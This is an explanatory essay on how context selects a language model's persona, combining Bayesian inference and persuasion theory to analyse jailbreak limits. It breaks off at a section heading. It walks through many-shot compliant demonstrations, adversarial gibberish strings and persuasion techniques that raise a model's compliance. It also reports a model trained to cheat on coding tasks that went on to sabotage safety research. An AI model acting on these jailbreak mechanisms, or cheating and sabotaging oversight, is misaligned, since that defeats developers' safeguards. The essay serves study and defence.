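# How context decides which character a language model plays: persuasion theory, jailbreak limits and defences

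## What does it mean to say that context sets a model's persona?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Formally, it is just a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | tokens so far). To generate text, the surrounding software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the result.

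The context is all the tokens so far. In a chat product, that means everything the model reads before its next output: the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that users normally never see, the user's messages, any documents or tool results, and the model's own earlier replies. The numerical weights produced by training stay fixed during a conversation, so two conversations with the same model can diverge only because their contexts differ or because the sampling came out differently. Researchers call a change in behaviour that comes from the context alone "in-context learning". In the textbook case, the prompt contains a few demonstrations, which are example exchanges that show how the model should respond, and the model continues the pattern.

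Developers make a chat model in two stages. Pre-training adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no special tendency to be useful. It can still act as an assistant if someone gives it a document formatted as a dialogue and has it write one side. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a 2021 example in which the document opened with fourteen sample conversations featuring a helpful assistant. Post-training then trains the model further on such dialogues, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and suppressing harmful ones. In these dialogues, the model writes the lines of a character called the Assistant.

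### Why predicting text involves predicting speakers

Language models learn about characters because people wrote the training text, and what a person writes next depends on who that person is. The training objective itself contains nothing about characters. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Grammar and general knowledge help a lot in predicting the next word. But if the model samples "sentient", then to continue plausibly it has to predict what else someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would say, and facts about rutabagas are of little help.

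Andreas also tested this with an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. The A-type believes one list of statements, the B-type believes a different list, and the third type believes everything on both lists, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. A reader can soon guess the author's type, since one statement found only on the B list rules out the A-type, and a long run of statements from the A list makes the third type less and less likely. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict 10,000 such articles of ten statements each, with no labels showing who wrote them. By the fifth token of an unseen article, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. Setting the initial state to the average for A-type articles made the network write A-type statements 89% of the time. Although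 the encyclopedia and the network are each incoherent as a whole, the network writes like one particular author within any single article.

A persona is a character whose traits predict how the text attributed to it will continue. It may be a real person, a fictional one, a robot from a film, or a type such as an impatient forum moderator.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes that a dialogue system holds a distribution over the characters it might be playing, which narrows as the conversation proceeds. The system is therefore not quite like an actor who picks a part and then performs it. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chat model to think of an object, questions it and then gives up, the model will name an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may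 name a different object that fits equally well. The model never settled on one object during the questioning, and each answer only reduced the set of objects consistent with the transcript. (A model that first writes private notes could record an object there, but the notes are then part of the context.) The paper takes no position on whether anything inside the network explicitly represents the characters.

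### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied this picture to chat assistants and called the resulting theory the persona selection model. Pre-training gives a language model a distribution over personas, including a range of hypotheses about whether the character labelled "Assistant" is, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training updates that distribution, with the training examples as evidence. Each example pairs an input with a reply, and shifts weight towards hypotheses on which the Assistant would have given that reply and away from the others. The result is still a distribution, so the context of a particular conversation can condition it further.

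The same operation thus happens slowly in the weights and quickly in the context. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes how training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Subversive or malicious characters cheat, so the training made Claude more likely to play such characters in other situations too. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, the wider misbehaviour went away, because an obliging character also cheats when asked to. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's official account of Claude's intended character, that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is.

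Marks and colleagues qualify the theory in ways that affect any argument built on it. They allow that post-training teaches new abilities. For instance, no character in the pre-training text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, and on their account the model learns that the Assistant knows it. They expect the Assistant to vary between contexts. They also grant that some inputs make a chat model drop the character altogether and continue text like a base model, and that the model can simulate the Assistant clumsily.

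The main open question is how complete the theory is. At one extreme, the language model has no aims of its own and is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. At the other, nicknamed the "masked shoggoth" after a monster from horror fiction, an alien agent plays the Assistant for its own reasons. If something like the second view were true, knowing the persona would help much less in predicting what the system will do. Anthropic adds that later systems may behave less like characters, because the personas come from pre-training and developers have been scaling up post-training since 2025.

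The idea circulated well before it had this name. Marks and colleagues do not claim it as original and credit Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus. Shanahan and colleagues also took their vocabulary from janus's 2022 essay on language models as simulators. Cleo Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023) already contained a small explicit version, which assigns prior probabilities to two characters, one well-behaved and one deceptive, and updates them by Bayes' rule on the text in the context. By October 2026, *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) had described the persona selection model as commonly discussed.

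### The arithmetic

Write the theory as a formula and it becomes possible to calculate with it. Let k stand for a persona. Then

P(next text | context) = Σₖ P(k | context) × P(next text | k, context)

The model's prediction is the average of what each persona would write next, weighted by how probable each persona is given the context. This weight, P(k | context), is the persona's posterior. Its prior, P(k), is its probability before the model reads the context, so for a chat model the prior already includes the effects of post-training.

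*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) states the general version of this formula for "latent predictive models", of which personas are one kind. The formula holds exactly for an idealised network trained to perfection on sequences from a known set of sources. Real networks only approximate it, and a commercial model's training text does not come with a known set of sources. *R²A* (2026) splits behaviour into selecting a persona and realising it, but adds that this split describes what the model does overall and need not match separate parts inside it.

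The formula on its own also rules nothing out, because you can write any distribution over text as a weighted average in countless ways. It becomes a testable claim when the k's are characters with stable traits, so that a trait shown in one part of the context predicts later behaviour on an unrelated matter.

The posterior follows from Bayes' rule: it is proportional to the prior times the probability that the persona gives to the context. Divide this expression for one persona by the same expression for another, and the constant of proportionality cancels. For a rule-breaking persona R and the Assistant A, that leaves

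P(R | context) / P(A | context) = [P(R) / P(A)] × [P(context | R) / P(context | A)]

The left side is the posterior odds, and the first bracket is the prior odds. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the text is under R than under A. If the context has several pieces that are independent given the persona, their likelihood ratios multiply. The logarithms of those ratios therefore add to the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities.

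Suppose a model has just these two personas. The rule-breaking persona, R, can be a version of the Assistant that complies with anything; it need not be a different character with a different name. R has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, so the prior odds of R to A are 1 to 999. Suppose also that R grants a forbidden request 80% of the time and that A, a rather permissive Assistant, grants it 20% of the time. Someone then fills the context with demonstrations in which the model's side of the conversation grants such requests. Each demonstration is four times as likely under R as under A, so after n of them the odds of R to A are 4ⁿ to 999.

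| Demonstrations | Odds, R to A | Posterior of R | Chance of granting the next request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 16 : 999 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 256 : 999 | 20.4% | 32.2% |
| 5 | 1,024 : 999 | 50.6% | 50.4% |
| 6 | 4,096 : 999 | 80.4% | 68.2% |
| 8 | 65,536 : 999 | 98.5% | 79.1% |

R becomes the more probable persona after five demonstrations, because 4⁵ is 1,024, which just exceeds 999. The last column, calculated with the mixture formula, barely moves for the first two demonstrations and then climbs quickly, although each demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds. It levels off at 80% because an average of the two personas cannot grant requests more often than R does. A refusal among the examples would have a likelihood ratio of one to four and cancel one demonstration.

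If the model's prior for R is one in a million, a thousand times smaller than before, it needs ten demonstrations instead of five. With the original prior, cutting the likelihood ratio from four to two has about the same effect, since 2¹⁰ is also 1,024. So in this toy example, a developer who makes the bad persona a thousand times rarer only doubles the length of the prompt needed to bring it back.

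The weakest assumption here is that the pieces of evidence are independent. Five near-copies of one exchange don't count as five separate pieces of evidence. A likelihood ratio can also change completely with the surrounding text, as it did when Anthropic's training prompts asked the model to cheat.

### What the thesis claims

The thesis that context decides the character combines three claims, each of which could be false separately. The first is that, with the weights fixed, the context determines the posterior over personas. The second is that this posterior governs how the model behaves. The third is that whoever writes the context can therefore choose the behaviour by choosing text with the right likelihood ratios.

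One claim is that language models infer personas, in the sense that their outputs shift as they would if the models were updating a posterior over characters. This is an empirical question, and Andreas's toy network answers it only for toy models. The evidence for larger models is suggestive. For example, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model under a generic assistant prompt at first gives low probability to text written in another character's voice, and that most of this effect fades within several dozen tokens.

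Another claim is that the context is the evidence for which persona the model is playing. In one sense this is trivially true, because the model has no other evidence during a conversation. But the context appears twice in the mixture formula, in the weights and in what each persona writes, so a prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its persona. A user who asks for an answer in French, for example, gets French from the same Assistant. The same ambiguity applies to jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak may raise the probability of a character who would comply, or it may leave the Assistant in place and mislead it about what it is helping with. A defence against one of these could do nothing about the other.

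The remaining claim, that whoever writes the context controls the result, is the strongest of the three, and it does not follow from the other two. Bayes' rule never raises a prior of zero, so the writer can only choose among characters to which training has given some probability. The writer also needs text that is much more likely under the target persona than under its rivals, and such text may not exist. This can also be a problem for a writer who wants good behaviour, because Nardo's deceptive character behaves well most of the time, and a long record of good behaviour is therefore only weak evidence against it. The writer's control also depends on how the model treats evidence that somebody has picked on purpose. In the running example, the model updates on five staged demonstrations as though they were a fair sample of how its character behaves, but a reader who suspected staging would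 update much less. Finally, in most products no single party writes the whole context.

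## Do language models really infer which character they are playing?

Language models learn by minimising log loss. The loss on each token in the training text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. When the text comes from many sources, the predictor with the lowest average loss uses Bayes' rule to infer the source from the text so far. This is a good theoretical reason to expect something like persona inference, but the evidence that real chat models do it is more mixed.

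### Why predicting text rewards inference

Suppose a training set consists of sequences of coin flips. Half come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and the sequences aren't labelled by coin. Across the whole set, the first flip is heads half the time. But among the sequences that start with heads, 80% come from the heads-heavy coin, so the second flip is heads 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). After two heads in a row, the third flip is heads 76% of the time.

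Log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal these frequencies. A Bayesian who knew about both coins and was inferring which one produced the sequence would make the same predictions. A network that matches the frequencies therefore behaves as though it were inferring the coin, whether or not it represents the coins internally.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the general argument. Let τ stand for a source, let P(τ) be the probability that a training text comes from it, and let ξ be the overall distribution of text that results, so that ξ(text) = Σ P(τ) × P(text | τ), summed over sources. Then for any predictor π,

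average log loss of π − average log loss of ξ = KL(ξ ‖ π) ≥ 0

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how badly π approximates ξ and is zero only if the two are identical, so no predictor can beat ξ. By the rules of probability, ξ's forecast for the next token follows the mixture formula for personas, with sources in place of characters.

Real networks only approximate this ideal. Genewein and colleagues warn that limited capacity, imperfect training or input unlike the training text may keep frontier models from reaching it, though they expect better models to come closer. The argument also applies only to prediction. Much of post-training rewards good replies instead of accurate predictions, and the derivation does not imply that the post-trained model's output is still a Bayesian posterior. Marks and colleagues' theory depends on the extra hypothesis that it is.

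The idea that in-context learning is inference of this kind goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their example is a prompt that pairs famous people with their nationalities and ends with Marie Curie's name, which a language model completes with "Polish". On their account, the model has inferred a hidden "concept" that the examples share, in this case the usual pattern of a short biography. They proved that, for text from a family of simple generators called hidden Markov models, the predictor's best guess becomes optimal as examples accumulate. The proof needs each example to favour the right concept over its rivals by more than the error that the odd format introduces. (Real biographies don't jump from one person to the next after a few words.)

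Xie and colleagues also trained networks on synthetic text with this structure. The networks learned in context, and the hidden concepts in the training data were crucial to this. Even though the text was designed around the theory, the networks' accuracy depended on the order of the examples, which an ideal reader who knew the examples were independent would ignore. The concepts in this work are also more like topics or tasks than characters, and a model could be good at inferring tasks without inferring anything about who is speaking.

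### Beliefs inside small networks

To test whether a network keeps track of the source, researchers look at its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each token, because behaviour that matches Bayes' rule isn't enough to show this. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from generators with a few hidden states. Since they had built the generators, they could calculate the correct belief state after any sequence, which is the probability an ideal observer would give each hidden state.

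One generator had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the correct belief states, and the fractal appeared in the map's output. It appeared even when they fitted the map on only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

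Another generator produces two random bits followed by a third bit that depends on both. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. A network that stored only its next prediction would merge those states, but this one kept them apart. Distances between its activations closely tracked distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and tracked distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Persona inference requires the same ability, because a con artist and an honest adviser may open a conversation with the same sentence, and the model must retain any evidence about which one is talking until their words diverge.

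These generators had three to five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues showed that the network represents the right beliefs, but did not test whether it arrives at them by anything like Bayesian updating.

### Character traits inside chat models

Without a known set of sources, nobody can calculate the correct belief state for a commercial model. Researchers instead look for directions in its activations that are associated with particular traits. Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known version, persona vectors, in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait, then subtracts the average activations on responses that don't show the trait from the average on responses that do. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector while the model generates text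 strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

Chen and colleagues found that system prompts, demonstrations and further training can all move a model along the same directions, for traits such as sycophancy and malice. This fits the idea that training and context affect the persona in the same kind of way. It is less clear that a model's position along a direction measures the probability it assigns to a character. A model halfway along the malice direction might assign a 50% probability to a thoroughly malicious character, or nearly all its probability to a mildly malicious one. Sampling many replies to the same prompt could distinguish these cases. In the first, about half the replies should be vicious and the rest normal, while in the second they should all be slightly unpleasant.

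In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters instead of single traits. They had three open-weight chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including lawyers, jesters, ghosts and hive minds. Each model answered 240 questions per role under five system prompts, and the researchers averaged its activations over the answers that stayed in role to get a vector for that role. They then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was within 3% of the full range from the reviewer and consultant end, but nearer the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over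 all the roles.

Moving a model's activations along the axis changes its behaviour. When a system prompt told Qwen to act as a debugger and the user asked its name, it identified itself as Qwen, a large language model. With its activations pushed away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as a human software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing activations towards the Assistant end made the models produce fewer harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign them a harmful persona.

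Lu and colleagues also steered base models along axes taken from their chat versions. When asked to complete sentences about their job, the base models then described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having religious vocations. This is some of the best evidence that post-training selects a persona from those that pre-training supplied, because the axes already had a similar meaning before the models were trained as assistants. However, the persona directions account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and the rest probably reflects content and wording.

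### Does the character carry over?

If context selects a character, a character established on one topic should affect behaviour on another. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an innocuous question. In the second, the user made a harmful request. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied in the second turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model complied more often as the demon. The role instructions were still in the context when the harmful request arrived, so some of the effect may come from the model simply following them.

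The models also moved away from the Assistant when nobody asked them to. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models stayed near their usual position when helping with coding and writing. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted well away from the Assistant end, whichever AI played the user. Persona inference is a plausible explanation, because in text written by people, someone who confides their despair is more often talking to a friend than to a consultant.

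The details of the drift fit the theory less well. Lu and colleagues found that the meaning of the user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. If each message added its own amount to the log-odds, we would expect the latest message to predict the movement better than the position, since the position would also depend on everything that came before.

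There are innocent explanations for this. Messages in the same conversation resemble each other, so the latest one carries information about the earlier ones. The axis probably reflects how the model writes as well as which character it is playing, since an Assistant that agrees to write a ghost's monologue has to sound like a ghost while writing it. Still, it would be a mistake to treat a model's position on the axis as a running total of the evidence about its character.

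### Tests that exact Bayesian updating fails

A Bayesian can't learn anything from their own guesses. Suppose a Bayesian has watched 50 coin flips and gives the next one a 60% chance of heads. They then make up 25 more flips by sampling from their predictions, and estimate the chance of heads on the flip after those. The made-up flips may raise or lower the estimate in any one run, but over many runs it must average 60%. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It holds for any Bayesian who regards the order of the observations as irrelevant.

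In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether models learn from context as a Bayesian would. The models are now several generations old and include Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models, with GPT-4 the main exception, stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they generated 25 more. They left that range more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

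Some of this may be accumulated error. Falck and colleagues point out that even when a slip is unlikely at any one step, the chance of at least one grows quickly over a long sequence (at 1% per step, it reaches 63% after 100 steps). *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning (2025)* accordingly assumes that Bayesian behaviour has to be enforced, and does so by varying the order of the data and filtering out generated examples that break the pattern. A chat product doesn't do this. The model's replies go straight back into its context, so if its own text shifts its beliefs on average, its character can drift even when the user supplies no new evidence.

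Some models also update too slowly. As the number of observed flips grew, uncertainty shrank more slowly in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 than Bayes' rule requires, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came close to the right rate. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, likewise fit models' behaviour very well with a version of Bayes' rule in which evidence builds up more slowly than the number of demonstrations. It is fair to call this Bayesian in form, but they estimate the slower build-up from the data, and it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule for independent evidence.

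Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the exact tests and ask how much the failures cost. Their measure is the extra log loss compared with an ideal Bayesian. Given 256 earlier symbols in a two-symbol task, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction and the 14B version lost 0.011, where guessing a fair coin flip costs a whole bit. (These figures include a small adjustment that keeps every probability above zero.)

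Any sensible method may predict well after 256 observations, so Chlon and colleagues also tested very short sequences, where Bayesian prediction differs sharply from repeating the observed frequencies. After one symbol, the frequency method gives every other symbol a probability of zero. The Qwen models gave unseen symbols some probability, and their predictions were much closer to the Bayesian ones.

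They traced the order effects to positional encoding, which gives a transformer the position of each token. Small transformers trained without it showed no order effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each demonstration cut the variation between orderings by a factor of about 21, but made the probabilities slightly less accurate. The effect of order varies a lot between models. When the context contained documents as evidence for a factual question, averaging over different document orders improved Qwen2.5-7B's log loss about ten times as much as Llama 3.1 8B's.

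This is a good answer to the claim that language models aren't Bayesian in any useful sense, but it gives much less support to an argument about manipulation. Chlon and colleagues measure average losses on sequences that weren't chosen to cause errors. Someone manipulating a model can look for the unusual context in which it departs furthest from the Bayesian ideal, and the error there can be very large even when the average error is small. The controlled tests on both sides of this dispute also use flips, digits and short records, so they are only indirect evidence about personas.

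### Nonsense strings

Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that such contexts exist. They used the weights of open models to search automatically for strings of text that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The strings they found were mostly gibberish, and it's hard to see how gibberish could be evidence that the Assistant is the sort of character who complies.

Marks and colleagues reply that these strings exploit faults in the network and so corrupt how it portrays the Assistant, much as getting a novelist drunk might make their characters behave oddly. They add that the search looks for strings that make the reply begin compliantly. Once that beginning is in the context, it is ordinary evidence that the Assistant is complying, and the model continues accordingly.

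The point about beginnings is good because it can be tested. If it is right, the string should make little difference once the reply is under way. The appeal to faults is weaker by itself, because a theory is very hard to refute if every awkward input can be dismissed as a fault. But there is some independent evidence for it. Genewein and colleagues optimised "soft" prompts, sequences of numerical vectors that correspond to no actual tokens. These could make even untrained networks, with random weights, decent predictors of coin flips. An untrained network has learned no sources and no characters, so the soft prompts must have acted directly on its internal workings. Ordinary users can't enter such vectors, but the experiment shows that an input can control a network without giving it evidence about anything.

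So the reply keeps persona inference as an account of how models respond to readable text, but the account doesn't cover inputs that change behaviour without giving evidence about character. A defence that only makes bad characters less probable may do nothing to stop those inputs.

### Other explanations for readable text

A model might also grant a request just because the last fifty replies in the context did, without inferring a character. Bigelow and colleagues' experiments already rule out the simplest kind of copying. In their data, the model answers "yes" or "no" to whether it would make a given statement, and the answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half. Repeating the most common answer would therefore match the persona only half the time, yet with enough demonstrations the model's answers come to match it. The model could still succeed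 by copying its answer from the most similar earlier statement. Bigelow and colleagues also ran a version in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news, a task with no persona in it. Testing whether the demonstrations also change behaviour they never covered would separate the two explanations. A model that has answered fifty questionnaire items like a narcissist should also write a more self-important cover letter if it has inferred a narcissist, but not if it is only matching answers to statements.

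The Assistant may instead stay the same character and give in to pressure, as people do. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) report that, across 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, classic persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority raised average compliance with two objectionable requests from 33% to 72%. Human writing is full of people who yield to authority and flattery, so we would expect a model of a humanlike assistant to yield too. That is still persona simulation, but the context changes the character's decision but not its identity. One test would be to follow the successful request with an unrelated one that carries no pressure. The model should remain more willing than usual if it has switched to a rule-breaking character, and return to roughly normal if it merely gave in.

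The hardest alternative to test is that something other than a persona has goals of its own. Besides the masked shoggoth, Marks and colleagues describe a milder case in which post-training on user engagement teaches a model to switch characters whenever the user seems bored. Each character might be ordinary, and only the switching would serve engagement. A test could compare contexts that contain the same evidence about character but differ in whether a switch would serve the suspected goal. Persona inference predicts the same character in both. A goal that persisted across very different characters would also be evidence against persona inference. None of the experiments above was designed to look for either result.

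### How literally to take the posterior

The evidence supports treating the posterior over personas as an approximate description of a model's average behaviour. It is good enough to predict which way a piece of readable text will push a model, and that the push will often spread to other subjects, but not to supply exact thresholds. In the two-persona example, the rule-breaking character becomes the more probable one after five demonstrations, but that number assumes that each demonstration counts in full, that their order doesn't matter and that the model's own replies add nothing. The tests give reasons to doubt all three assumptions. The approximation is weakest when someone has optimised the context against the model. A developer could use this arithmetic to estimate how a typical long conversation will change the Assistant, but not to certify that no prompt below a certain length can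 overturn it.

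## What does economic theory say about choosing what someone else sees?

Bayes' rule determines how far a given piece of text should move a reader's beliefs, whoever picked the text. Economists have a well-developed theory of what happens when the person who picks it cares about what the reader does next. In the standard model, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a sender controls the information, and a receiver updates on it and acts. The sender can gain even though the receiver is perfectly rational and knows both what the sender wants and how the sender chose the information. The limit on that gain depends on the receiver's prior. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use the economic model to score language models as persuaders, but this doesn't establish whether it also describes a prompt and the language model that reads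 it.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The state is whatever the receiver would like to know, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The sender and receiver start with the same prior over states. Before learning the state, the sender announces a signalling rule, which gives the probability of each message in each state. The receiver sees the rule and one message, updates her beliefs, and takes the action that is best for her given her posterior. The sender can't change the rule afterwards, or hide or alter the message it produces. Economists call this commitment, and much of the sender's power depends on it.

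In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both mistakes equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts, as the prosecutor prefers. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and this choice is the signalling rule because the law requires a full report of the results.

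Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant is then guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. If the investigation implicated any more innocent people, that probability would fall below 50% and she would convict nobody.

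The judge knows all this and still has no reason to ignore the report. If she follows it, she gets 70 verdicts right, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also get 70 right by acquitting everyone without looking at the evidence, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

### The averaging constraint

The prosecutor can't do better than 60% because a rational receiver's posteriors must average out to her prior. This follows directly from Bayes' rule, which gives P(guilty | m) = P(guilty and m) / P(m) for each message m. Multiply both sides by P(m) and add up over all the messages:

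Σₘ P(m) × P(guilty | m) = Σₘ P(guilty and m) = P(guilty)

Economists call this condition Bayes plausibility. In the example, the judge's posterior is 50% in 60% of cases and 0% in the other 40%, which averages to 30%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that every set of posteriors that averages to the prior results from some signalling rule. The rule sends message m in state ω with probability P(m) × P(ω | m) / P(ω). The probability of accusing an innocent defendant, for example, is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7, or three in seven. The sender can therefore choose the posteriors directly and work out the rule afterwards.

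A general ceiling follows. Suppose the receiver gives a claim a prior probability of p and acts on it only if her posterior reaches some higher threshold t. Let q be the share of cases in which it does. Those cases contribute at least q × t to the average posterior, and the rest can't contribute less than zero. Since the average is p,

q ≤ p / t

The sender reaches this ceiling when the receiver's confidence in the claim is exactly t in the successful cases and zero in all the others. A judge who needed to be 90% sure would convict at most a third of defendants. If the prior is 1 in 1,000 and the threshold is 50%, the sender can succeed in at most 0.2% of cases.

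The ceiling limits how often persuasion succeeds, but not how far a single message can shift someone's belief. One message can raise the receiver's belief from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty if such messages are rare enough.

### Reading the answer off a graph

A graph of the prosecutor's chance of a conviction against the judge's probability of guilt is a step, with a height of 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. At the prior of 0.3 the height is 0, so a prosecutor who provides no information has no chance of a conviction.

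A signalling rule replaces the single point at 0.3 with several points on the graph, one for each message. The averaging constraint requires their weighted average to be at 0.3 on the horizontal axis, and the height of that average is the prosecutor's average payoff. With two messages, the average lies on the straight line between the two points, so the prosecutor does best by choosing the points whose line is highest at 0.3. That line runs from the bottom left corner to the top of the step at 0.5, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

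Doing the same for every prior gives a new curve, which here rises in a straight line to 1 at a prior of 0.5 and then stays flat. Economists call this concavification, because the new curve is the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) that stays on or above the original graph. The sender gains from disclosure exactly when the new curve is above the original graph at the prior.

If the sender's payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief, no line between two points on its graph passes above it, so disclosure can't help. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The bureaucrat's effort rises with the project's expected benefit, but less and less steeply. Good news then raises effort by less than equally bad news lowers it, so a trial of the project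 would on average reduce effort. If the payoff bends upwards throughout, the sender should reveal everything.

Many real choices are closer to the judge's, with a short list of actions and a threshold between them. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender then gains whenever there is something the sender would want the receiver to know and the receiver isn't already indifferent between actions. The judge acquits by default, so the prosecutor loses nothing by making her surer that some defendants are innocent, and this makes it possible to raise her belief in the guilt of others enough that she convicts. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, points out that a school can similarly improve its students' job prospects by giving coarse grades, even if employers understand the grading policy perfectly.

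### How far honest evidence can mislead

A closely related limit applies to evidence that nobody has picked. Suppose that a text really does come from the Assistant, A, and that a reader keeps track of the odds of a rule-breaking persona, R, against A. Each new token x multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio. Since A is producing the text, x turns up with probability P(x | text so far, A). The average multiplier is therefore

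Σₓ P(x | text so far, A) × [P(x | text so far, R) / P(x | text so far, A)] = Σₓ P(x | text so far, R) = 1

So the odds have the martingale property, and the next token leaves them unchanged on average. (If R sometimes writes tokens that A never would, the sum is below 1 and the odds fall on average.) A maximal inequality, usually credited to the mathematician Jean Ville, then limits how high the odds can climb at any point in the text:

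P(odds ever reach c times their starting value | A) ≤ 1 / c

To see why, suppose the reader stops when the odds reach c times their starting value or after a million tokens, whichever comes first. On average, each token leaves the odds unchanged, so the expected odds at stopping equal the starting odds. If the reader hits the target with probability q, those cases contribute at least q × c times the starting odds to that average, so q × c can't exceed 1. The same argument works for any limit in place of a million.

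In the two-persona example, the odds of R to A start at 1 to 999, so the chance that honest text from A ever makes them even is at most 1 in 999. Each exchange multiplies the odds by 4 if it is a grant (probability 0.2) and by 0.25 if it is a refusal (probability 0.8). The average multiplier is therefore 1, but over many exchanges rare runs of grants account for most of that average. Ten honest exchanges typically contain two grants and eight refusals, which divide the odds by 4,096. R becomes the more probable persona only if grants at some point outnumber refusals by five, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. A person who writes the exchanges can make R more probable by writing five grants.

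The inequality holds even if the pieces of evidence are dependent, but the reader must use the true probabilities with which A produces the text and fix R in advance, since anyone can invent a persona afterwards that fits a given text perfectly. It covers every point in the text at once, so it still holds when someone chooses only where to cut the text off, but it can fail when they choose which text to show. If A produces 1,000 separate conversations and the reader sees only the one that most favours R, the chance that it reaches even odds rises from about 0.1% to 62%.

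The bound still holds when the prosecutor designs the evidence, because the judge knows the prosecutor's rule and uses the right probability for each message. The odds of guilt start at 3 to 7 and must rise by a factor of 7/3 to reach even, so at most three in seven innocent defendants can look that guilty. The prosecutor's best rule reaches this limit exactly. The bound does not protect a credulous receiver, who treats chosen evidence as if it had arisen naturally.

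### When the sender cannot commit

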